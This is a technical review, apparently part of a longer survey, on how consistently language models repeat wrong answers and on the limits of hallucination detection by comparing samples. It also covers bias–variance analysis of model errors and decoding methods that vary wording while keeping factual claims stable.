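Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if it and all 15 samples entailed each other, and *inconsistent* otherwise. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ.

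Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing samples therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors.

On four models, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. The lower scores are largely due to the researchers selecting self-consistent errors because all the samples agreed, so their entropy is close to zero and can't be higher than that of a stable correct answer. But methods that don't compare samples, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

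The researchers also gave each answer to a second language model and trained a classifier on that model's activations too. When they trained the classifiers on one question set and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. This may work partly because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

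Other results on shared errors are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The 9.6% and the 87% aren't directly comparable. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-text answers, counted every question on which Qwen made a repeated error, and required Llama to repeat that error on every sample. In the legal benchmark, models chose from a few options, and the 87% covers only the models that failed. A second model is therefore probably more useful for checking a free-text date than for checking a choice among a few tempting options.

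Judge models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made their ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The most accurate judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent, even when the judges came from different providers.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

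Besides comparing samples, a tester may be able to look at the probabilities the model gave its tokens. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) combines the two signals to sort wrong answers into four kinds, whose initials give the scheme its name.

| Kind | Answer across samples | Token probabilities | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Changes | High | Comparing samples, or a judge model |
| Entrenched | Stays the same | High | A judge model with independent training |
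| Confabulation | Changes | Low | Any of the three methods |
| Knotted | Stays the same | Low | Token probabilities, or a judge model |

Drift would also count as confabulation in the broader sense that Farquhar and colleagues use. For each model and dataset, Chauhan chose the cut-offs between high and low that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples per question at temperature 1. The datasets were TriviaQA; PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame; HaluEval, which is built around plausible false answers; and SelfAware, which supplied questions with no known answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the best method of each type: sample comparison, token probabilities and judge models.

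| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
| HaluEval | 0.64–0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.67–0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.69–0.79 |
| SelfAware | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.50–0.53 |

On TriviaQA, errors were much harder to detect in the two stronger models. GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 59%, and Chauhan attributes the lower detection scores to entrenched errors making up a larger share of those that remain. That fits Tan and colleagues' results. On PopQA, however, comparing samples detected errors better for GPT-4o (0.77) than for Llama-3-8B (0.67), so stronger models' errors aren't always harder to detect.

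On the unanswerable questions, all the methods performed close to chance. Between 88% and 93% of the models' responses counted as confident inventions. The true figure may be a little lower, because the grader looked for phrases such as "I don't know" and could have missed rejections worded differently. An invented answer that the model repeats with high token probabilities looks like a known fact, and a judge model can't check it if nobody knows the answer. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions first, then either refusing them or looking for outside sources.

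The form of a question can also cause entrenched errors. PopQA uses fixed templates such as "What is X's occupation?", and Chauhan notes that when X is obscure, a model sometimes confidently repeats a common answer such as "politician".

### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate errors that repeat from errors that vary by dividing total error into *bias*, the error of the average answer, and *variance*, a measure of how far individual answers are from that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to language models, mainly to find out whether advanced AI systems will fail in consistent or unpredictable ways.

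Let f be the list of probabilities that a run gives to the possible answers, and f̄ the average of f over runs. Let y be the correct list, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. In the squared-error version,

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f̄ − f‖²

error = bias² + variance

The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and E means the average over runs. Suppose a model answers 1911 on 70% of runs and 1910 on 30%, and 1911 is correct. Then f is (1, 0) for a run that answers 1911 and (0, 1) for a run that answers 1910, and its average is (0.7, 0.3). The squared bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, the variance is 0.42, and the total error is 0.60.

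When each run gives a single answer, the variance equals the disagreement rate, 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. If the model gives the same answer on every run, the variance is zero and any remaining error is bias, whose size depends on which answer the model gives.

| What the model does | Variance | Squared bias if 1911 is right | Squared bias if 1910 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
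| Answers 1911 on 70% of runs and 1910 on 30% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Always answers 1911 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always says "70% for 1911, 30% for 1910" | 0 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Stating the probabilities removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Always choosing the more common answer also removes the variance, but its effect on the bias depends on whether that answer is right. It removes the bias if the answer is right and doubles the bias if the answer is wrong.

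Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as on the software tasks in SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. They drew at least 30 samples per question. For the main exam results, they used a logarithm-based version of the split and asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for a probability for each option instead of a letter.

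In the study, the 30 samples on GPQA and MMLU came from running ten prompts three times each, with a different random set of example questions in each prompt. The variance on these benchmarks therefore mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of the examples. On the safety questions, the researchers repeated the same prompt.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at their median reasoning length. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

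The two studies made different comparisons, so this result may not contradict Althoubi's. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long and short reasoning with it already on. When Hägele and colleagues allowed the models more reasoning, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This fits Althoubi's finding better.

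The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The result on easy questions matches what Tan and colleagues found on trivia and simple science, where repeated errors made up a growing share of the errors that remained as models got larger.

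A model's variance share can rise even as its answers become more stable. For example, if a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, the variance share rises from 50% to 80%.

The researchers also averaged the probabilities from up to 32 o4-mini runs. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and the bias stayed the same. Resampling alone therefore can't fix an error the model makes on average.

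### What an uncertain model should say

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and that its probabilities are *calibrated*, so that answers it gives a 60% probability are right 60% of the time. The model could sample from its probabilities, always give the likelier answer, abstain, or state the probabilities.

If the model samples, it answers A and is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6, and it answers B and is right with probability 0.4 × 0.4, for a total of 52%. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. The last column of the table gives the expected squared error from the formula above, where lower is better.

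| Policy | Right | Wrong | Disagreement rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A or B | 52% | 48% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Always answer A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0% | No answer to score |
| Always state "60% A, 40% B" | No single answer | No single answer | 0% | 0.48 |

If the user wants only one answer to a question like this, committing to A is better than sampling because it is both more accurate and more stable.

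Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the model should answer whenever p is above 50%. If a wrong drug dose loses nine times as much as a right one gains, the model should answer only when p is above 90%.

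Stating the probabilities is usually the best of the four policies, because readers can decide how much a wrong answer would matter to them. Someone settling a bet can go with A, and a nurse can look up the dose. It also gives every reader the same claim. But the advantage depends on calibration. If A were right on only 30% of such questions, the stated probabilities would have an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.60, compared with 0.50 for saying "50% each".

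Committing also concentrates the errors. If a thousand people ask one such question and the model always answers A, there is a 40% chance that all thousand get the wrong answer. With sampling, about 400 or 600 of them would get it wrong, depending on which answer is right. More people are wrong on average with sampling, but any two who compare answers may well find that they differ.

### How stability can hide doubt

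A checker that resamples the model is in the same position as those users. If the model samples A with probability 60% and B with 40%, the chance that ten answers all agree is only 0.6%, so the checker will almost certainly see that the model is unsure. If the model always answers A, all ten will agree, whether its probability for A was 60% or 99%.

This has already happened to some extent in models trained to be helpful assistants. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group under a measure of shared word pairs. With an embedding measure, the figure was 79%, so it depends heavily on how the answers are compared. When all ten answers fall into one group, entropy over the groups is zero and can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On those questions, the entropy of the model's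 token probabilities still contained a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60.

The share of such questions was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained as an assistant. In another family of models, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4.0% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. Liu concludes that preference training is responsible. But the size of the effect varies greatly, from 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, which also went through preference training, so the training recipe seems to matter a lot.

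For claim stability, ten answers that all make the same claim are a good result. But when answers stop differing between runs, users lose a sign of the model's uncertainty, unless the developer supplies another. A service could draw several answers before replying and report the share that agreed, so the user would see "A (6 of 10 runs)" instead of "A". That share would show how much the model's answers vary, but not whether its most common answer is a misconception.

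### Training a model to vary when it is wrong

Another approach is to restore the variation. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, LLaMA3-8B gave identical outputs over ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers, which semantic entropy therefore can't detect.

They tried two kinds of further training:

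- *Diverse examples*: they paired each question with several rewordings of its correct answer and trained the model to produce all of them. A judge model removed sets whose answers didn't all mean the same.
- *Diverse preferences*: they showed the model a list of varied answers and a list of repetitive ones, and trained it to prefer the varied list.

All the answers in a set had the same meaning, so the training rewarded different wording, not different facts. The researchers found that the training still raised semantic entropy more when the model was wrong than when it was right. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned a fact firmly can reword its answer without changing the fact, but when it is guessing, a different opening can lead to a different guess.

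The table shows average results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The accuracy column covers only TriviaQA, where accuracy changed most.

| Further training | Average AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
| Ordinary examples, one answer each | 0.74 | 55% |
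| Diverse examples | 0.75 | 58% |
| Diverse preferences | 0.75 | 66% |
| Diverse examples, then diverse preferences | 0.76 | 58% |

Ordinary training accounts for about two thirds of the gain from diverse examples, so the diversity itself adds only a little on average. But with the threshold set so that 80% of correct answers passed, training on diverse examples let fewer wrong answers through. On NQ-Open, 19.0% of them passed instead of 33.7%, and on SQuAD, 22.4% passed instead of 30.3%.

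Training on diverse preferences looks like a better choice than training on diverse examples, because it improved detection about as much without lowering accuracy. Training on examples reduced accuracy on TriviaQA whether or not the examples were diverse.

This training makes correct answers vary more in wording, which the stability requirement allows, but it also makes wrong answers vary more in their claims. That variation helps users catch errors only if they compare several answers. The training also doesn't help with questions that have several valid answers. On NQ-Open, semantic entropy sometimes treated different correct answers as a sign of error.

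### Abstaining when answers differ

If a model's answers vary when it is unsure, a service can use that variation to decide when to abstain. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) draw five answers at temperature 0.7 and compute the entropy of the final answers. The system returns the majority answer if the entropy is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or asks the model to try again with step-by-step reasoning.

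They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 school mathematics problems, 50 general-knowledge questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC ranging from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It worked far better on the format instructions (0.96) than on general knowledge (0.66) or mathematics (0.68), so the overall figures overstate its usefulness for questions of fact. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% interval is wide (0.51 to 0.77).

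The rule can't catch an error that the model repeats on all five runs, and a model trained to always give its more likely answer would never trigger the rule.

The decision to abstain can also be unstable. Suppose a model answers 1911 on 90% of runs and 1910 on 10%, and the system draws five samples and answers only if they all agree. It will answer 1911 about 59% of the time and abstain about 41%. If an abstention counts as a different result, two users will get different results 48% of the time, compared with 18% if each received a single sample. Allowing one dissenting answer in five reduces the 48% to 15%, and always returning the majority answer reduces it to 1.7%.

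## Keeping wording varied while holding facts fixed

A service can keep its claims stable by always returning its model's most common answer, but the wording won't vary if everyone gets the same text. Raising the temperature is the usual way to vary wording, but it also makes the model more likely to change a name or a date.

### One temperature for the whole text

In the sentence "The famous physicist Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911," replacing "famous" with "renowned" or "won" with "received" leaves the claims unchanged, but changing "second" or "1911" alters them. The sampling software applies the same temperature to every token, whether or not changing that token would change a claim.

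Suppose that at temperature 1, when choosing an adjective, the model gives a 70% probability to "famous" and 10% to each of three similar words. When choosing a year, it gives 90% to 1911 and 10% to 1910. Sampling at a different temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results for each choice to add up to one.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "famous" | 94% | 70% | 47% |
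| Probability of "1911" | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| Two runs use different adjectives | 11% | 48% | 69% |
| Two runs give different years | 2% | 18% | 38% |

If the same temperature applies to the whole text, raising it makes both the adjective and the year more variable. If the software could use a temperature of 2 for the adjective and 0.5 for the year, two runs would differ in the adjective 69% of the time and in the year only 2% of the time.

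*Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model was asked who formulated the laws of motion at a low temperature, the three answers printed in the paper were "Sir Isaac Newton", "Isaac Newton" and "Newton". At a high temperature, one of the three credited Galileo and another got Newton's date of birth wrong.

Separate temperatures wouldn't fully stabilize the year, because its probability depends on the words before it. Suppose the model starts half its answers with "Marie Curie won" and half with "The prize went to". The probability of 1911 is 90% after the first opening but only 45% after the second, and 1910 has the rest. At temperature 1, two runs give different years 44% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely year, the first opening always leads to 1911 and the second to 1910, so two runs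 differ 50% of the time, which makes the answers slightly less stable than when the year is sampled.

A sentence's opening words can also commit the model to a false claim. If a sentence about Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize starts with "Together with", it has to name another winner, but she won that prize alone.

### Measuring variety among answers that agree

The share of same-claim pairs whose texts differ, W, treats one changed word the same as a completely new sentence. Three finer measures are common or easy to compute:

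- *Overlap between samples*: how many words or short phrases two answers share. P-BLEU averages this over pairs of answers, and a lower score means more variety.
- *Distinct phrases*: the number of different n-word sequences in all the answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. Researchers call this Distinct-n.
- *Phrasings per meaning*: the number of different texts in each group of answers that make the same claims.

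A plain count of phrasings gives rare and common ones equal weight. The effective number of phrasings is instead 1 / Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is phrasing i's share of its group. Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give an effective number of about 2.7, compared with a plain count of 3. Like the wording entropy H(Y | M), the effective number doesn't measure differences between claims.

Measures of overlap and distinct phrases count differences in facts as varied wording unless the tester first groups the answers by the claims they make. The table applies Distinct-2, which counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words, to three hypothetical models that each give four answers.

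| Model | Four answers | Different word pairs | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one text | "Curie won it in 1911" four times | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Varies the wording | "Curie won it in 1911" twice, "She won it in 1911" twice | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Varies the year | "Curie won it in" followed by 1909, 1910, 1911 and 1912 | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |

The model that changes the year gets the highest score, although it never changes its wording. If the tester compared only answers with the same claims, the tester would have no pairs to score for this model, and its disagreement rate would be 100%.

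People's judgements confirm that differences in vocabulary are a poor guide to whether factual answers differ in meaning. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people whether pairs of GPT-4o's responses were meaningfully different. On questions with one correct answer, a measure based on vocabulary had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the majority's verdict, and one based on embeddings had 0.43. Judge models told that the question had one correct answer matched the majority on all 15 such pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

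Training a model to maximize a raw diversity score can also backfire. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) reports that, in work on a training method called DARLING, rewarding different word sequences could lower mathematics scores, and a model could earn the reward by going off topic.

*Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) avoids part of the problem by measuring diversity only in correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's diversity was above 93% at temperature 0.5 with every sampling method. Higher temperatures barely increased it and significantly reduced accuracy. But this score measures repetition within each text, so a model that wrote the same paragraph on every run could get 100% if that paragraph didn't repeat itself.

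### Lower randomness where the facts are

An early method, factual-nucleus sampling, uses a token's position in the sentence to estimate whether it carries a fact. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", only the last two words are false.

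Their method modifies nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They shrink p as the sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lowest value p can reach. p returns to its starting value at each new sentence. With a starting p of 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, p falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth on. If the model assigned a 60% probability to 1911 and 40% to 1910, it could write either year at the start of a sentence but only 1911 from the fifth token on.

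Lee and colleagues had a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue each prompt ten times. They counted a named entity, such as a person or place, as an error if it didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives the results for prompts that were true.

| Method | Named-entity errors | Distinct-4 | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
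| Shrinking p, no reset or lower limit | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With ω at 0.3, the error rate was close to that of greedy decoding, and the texts were far more varied. Lowering p for the whole text also reduced errors, but factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors at the same level of diversity. However, the diversity score covers all ten continuations, so some of the variety may be in the facts rather than the wording.

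Position in the sentence is a crude guide, because facts can come early, as the date does in "In 1911, Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize." Randomness explains only some of the errors. Even with greedy decoding, the study's largest model (530 billion parameters) had an error rate of 21%. For example, it attributed the novel behind one film to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks.

Dynamic Focus Decoding, Luo and colleagues' method, looks inside the model instead. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can convert each layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The researchers noticed that the probabilities tend to settle early for grammatical words but only in the upper layers for facts such as "Newton". They measure the difference between the final probabilities p and an earlier layer's probabilities q with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

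KL = Σ pₓ log(pₓ / qₓ), over the likely tokens x

If the last layer gives "Newton" 90% and another name 10%, and an earlier layer gives the same figures, the divergence is zero. If the earlier layer gives "Newton" 1% and the other name 99%, it is 3.8. The method averages the divergence over all the earlier layers and turns the average, A, into a temperature for that token:

T = T₀ × (1/2)^(A/σ)

The temperature T halves each time the divergence rises by σ, and the base temperature T₀ is set so that T equals 1 at a typical divergence. If a typical divergence is 8 and σ is 4, then T₀ is 4. A token with a divergence of 6 then gets a temperature of 1.41, and a token with a divergence of 10 gets 0.71.

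The signal doesn't separate facts from wording cleanly. In the researchers' example sentence, the divergence at layer 15 is 11.5 for "Newton" and 6.7 for "Sir", but it is higher for the "of" in "laws of motion" (10.6) than for "England" (10.1). Lowering the temperature for "of" does little harm, because few other words would fit there.

The table shows Luo and colleagues' results from adding their method to nucleus sampling with Llama-3.1-8B. StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning. For Wikinews, the model continued news articles.

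| Test | Factual score before | After | P-BLEU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 40.3 | 44.2 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| StrategyQA, accuracy | 65.4 | 68.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Wikinews, FActScore | 52.0 | 53.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Accuracy and diversity both improved, but the researchers scored diversity over all the answers and didn't measure whether repeated answers to the same question made the same claims. Only 44% of TruthfulQA answers were both true and informative, so much of the variety could still be factual disagreement.

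A later test by Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, was less favourable. They added Dynamic Focus Decoding to five sampling methods, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on 1,500 TriviaQA questions rose by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, two of the five gains were statistically significant. Dynamic Focus Decoding also took 2.5 to 2.7 times as long per token. Luo and colleagues had reported at most 7% more arithmetic operations, but that figure doesn't measure time, which is what users notice. Ding and colleagues developed a competing method, so they had some incentive to find weaknesses in this one.

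Ding and colleagues' method lowers the scores of common words and of words the model has used recently. On TruthfulQA, it made vocabulary more varied with all nine sampling methods they tried. Factual scores also rose with all nine, but only one gain was significant on its own. They warn that more diversity doesn't necessarily mean better factuality.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the temperature during training wherever the model is uncertain about the next token, so that it explores more. This would be a bad rule for factual answers, because a model is also uncertain when it has to guess a date.

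### Combining a faithful and a natural distribution

When a model has a document with the relevant facts, it often copies whole passages, which keeps the facts right but makes the answer stiff. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, run the model with and without the document at each step and combine the two sets of scores:

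combined score = α × (score with document) + (1 − α) × (score without document)

The weight α depends on how confident the model is in each run and how much the two sets of probabilities differ. At the researchers' preferred setting, the document's share is 75% if both runs are equally confident and give the same probabilities, and it rises when the probabilities conflict. A further step raises the scores of likely tokens that are close to the document's content. In one example, the model's memory gives Michael Jordan 14 seasons and the document gives 15, and this step makes the model write 15.

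They compared this method, Collaborative Decoding, with ten others. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat on FaithDial, a set of conversations with supporting documents. The diversity score combines Distinct-1 to Distinct-4, and a judge model labeled each response as faithful to its document or not.

| Method | Diversity | Faithful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 31.4 | 86.9% |
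| Nucleus sampling | 35.6 | 79.7% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 34.1 | 82.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 90.4% |
| Collaborative Decoding | 35.6 | 90.8% |

Context-aware decoding amplifies the document's effect on the token scores, which makes the model faithful to the document but more likely to copy from it. Collaborative Decoding matched its faithfulness and the diversity of nucleus sampling.

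However, Collaborative Decoding doesn't give different users different wording. Its vocabulary is diverse, but it always takes the token with the highest score, so apart from rounding effects it writes the same text on every run. A service could sample from the combined scores instead, but Yang and colleagues avoided sampling because it tends to introduce errors. They also measured faithfulness only against the document, which may itself be wrong.

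### Settling the claims first

All these methods choose facts and wording in the same pass, and they need control over how each token is drawn, which most users of hosted models don't have. The alternative is to decide what the answer will claim before deciding how to phrase it. Researchers who generate text from databases have long separated the two. With a language model, the process could work like this:

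1. Draw several answers at the usual settings and split them into claims.
2. Choose the claims to keep, by majority vote or by checking a trusted source. Include the stated confidence and any required warnings.
3. Write them as a plain list, such as "event: second Nobel Prize; year: 1911; field: chemistry".
4. Give the model the list and ask it to express every item in its own words and add nothing. Use an ordinary temperature and a new seed.
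5. Compare the new text with the list in both directions, to find missing claims and added ones.
6. If the check fails, draw another version. After a few failures, return the list in a fixed sentence.

The temperature in step 4 can no longer change which year the model picks from memory, because the year is in the prompt. But if the service repeats steps 1 to 3 for every request, the lists can differ between users, even with voting. Storing the list for each common question avoids this. However, if a stored list is wrong, everyone gets the same error, and someone has to update the list when the facts change.

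The plain list should also reduce copying. A model that receives finished sentences may well return them almost unchanged.

The rewriting step can introduce new errors. The examples in the table are invented, but each is an easy mistake to make when rephrasing.

| Settled claims | Rewritten text | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge probably opened in 1932. | The bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | Drops the doubt |
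| Ibuprofen helps with headaches. Avoid it if you have a stomach ulcer. | Ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache. | Drops the warning |
| Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. | Curie won chemistry prizes in 1903 and 1911. | Attaches one field to both years |
| Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Curie shared her second Nobel Prize with her husband in 1911. | Adds a false detail |

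Experiments by Yang and colleagues give some idea of how often models make such errors when they already have the facts. On FaithDial, the team compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

| Model | Faithful, greedy | Faithful, top-k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.5% | 85.4% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.5 points |
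| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.9% | 91.6% | 0.3 points |

Sampling lowered faithfulness by 5 points in the smallest model and by almost nothing in the largest. This is encouraging for step 4, since services can use much larger models. Still, about 8% of the largest model's responses were unfaithful under either method. The rate would probably be lower for simple rewriting, because these were conversational replies, where the model could add its own remarks.

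Even a low error rate matters if the tolerance is tight. Suppose 3% of rewritten texts change a claim, each in a different way. Two users would then get different claims 5.9% of the time, which exceeds a 5% tolerance even though the list is identical. If the check in step 5 catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the good texts, the disagreement rate falls to about 0.6%, and the model has to write about 8% more versions. Like any comparator, the check may well miss a dropped "probably" more often than a changed year.

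### Sameness where variety is wanted

Many prompts have the opposite problem, because people want a choice of responses and models give much the same one each time. In an example from Jain and colleagues, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river.

Two collections of open-ended prompts from 2025, NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat, test for this sameness. "Artificial Hivemind" refers to the related tendency of different models to produce similar outputs. Jain and colleagues note that these collections contain only prompts that call for variety, so a model could do well by varying everything, including facts. They therefore sort prompts into eight types by what should vary. The table shows five.

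| Type of prompt | Example | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing but the wording |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Which facts and perspectives it covers |
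| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements such as theme and tone |

Their method classifies the prompt, then asks for the kind of variety that suits it. For a mathematics problem, the instruction tells the model that there is one correct answer and asks for different ways to reach it. For a story, it asks for a different tone, genre or point of view. The researchers report that this increased variety where it was wanted without affecting single-answer questions. For the metaphor about time, a map of the responses' embeddings covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area, depending on the model, but that is only one prompt.

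Raising the temperature is a weak way to vary a model's style, and it may change the facts more than the style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages it covered, and notes that temperature can noticeably affect meaning. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write 1,000 texts at each of three temperatures, from 0.3 to 1. A classifier that recognises AI-written text by its style was only slightly less accurate at the higher temperatures, and vocabulary variety remained its most useful feature.

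Sampler limits on unlikely tokens also exclude some ordinary human word choices. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study of five open models, which found that 8% to 18% of the tokens people chose in their own writing fell outside common limits. Relaxing the limits would allow those words, but it would also allow unlikely names and dates.

### A claim of diversity without a trade-off

*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, September 2026) proposes a way to get more varied answers without lowering the quality of any of them. The method builds on *arithmetic sampling*. Ordinary sampling picks an independent random point on the line of token probabilities for each answer. Arithmetic sampling treats the line as a circle, picks one random point and spaces the others evenly around it, so that the points are less likely to land on the same token. With three answers, for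 example, the points are a third of the circle apart.

Sato's method, DAST, improves the order of the tokens by putting those with similar meanings next to each other. In a model's standard vocabulary order, "Christmas" and "christmas" can be far apart, so evenly spaced points may land on both. When a small model was asked to name a day when most people call home, its three answers began with "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween" in the standard order, and with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother" in DAST's order.

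The method changes only the relationship between answers drawn together. Every point is still equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, so each answer, taken alone, has exactly the same probability distribution as before and the same chance of being right. The method adds about two microseconds per token.

Sato tested the method on ProtoQA, whose questions have many good answers. When 100 people named something they do before leaving for work, 43 said they shower, 30 have breakfast and 7 lock the door. A model that answers "shower" three times gets 43 points, and one that gives all three answers gets 80. Across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each giving three answers per question, sampling with evenly spaced points covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of people's answers than independent sampling. The new token order accounted for at most 0.33 percentage points of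 that gain, and its effect was clear for only two of the models.

Sato didn't measure whether answers to factual questions agreed across seeds, and the method should make them agree slightly less often. Suppose a model answers with just a year, and assigns a 90% probability to 1911 and 10% to 1910.

| Answers drawn together | Chance that at least one says 1910, independent | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
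| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |

With ten evenly spaced points, exactly one always lands on 1910, because 1910's section covers a tenth of the circle. Sato proves more generally that any text with probability p is certain to appear among 1/p answers, rounded up. This helps someone looking for a rare good idea, but it applies equally to a rare wrong date. In longer answers, the spacing mainly affects the opening words, so it probably affects a later date less.

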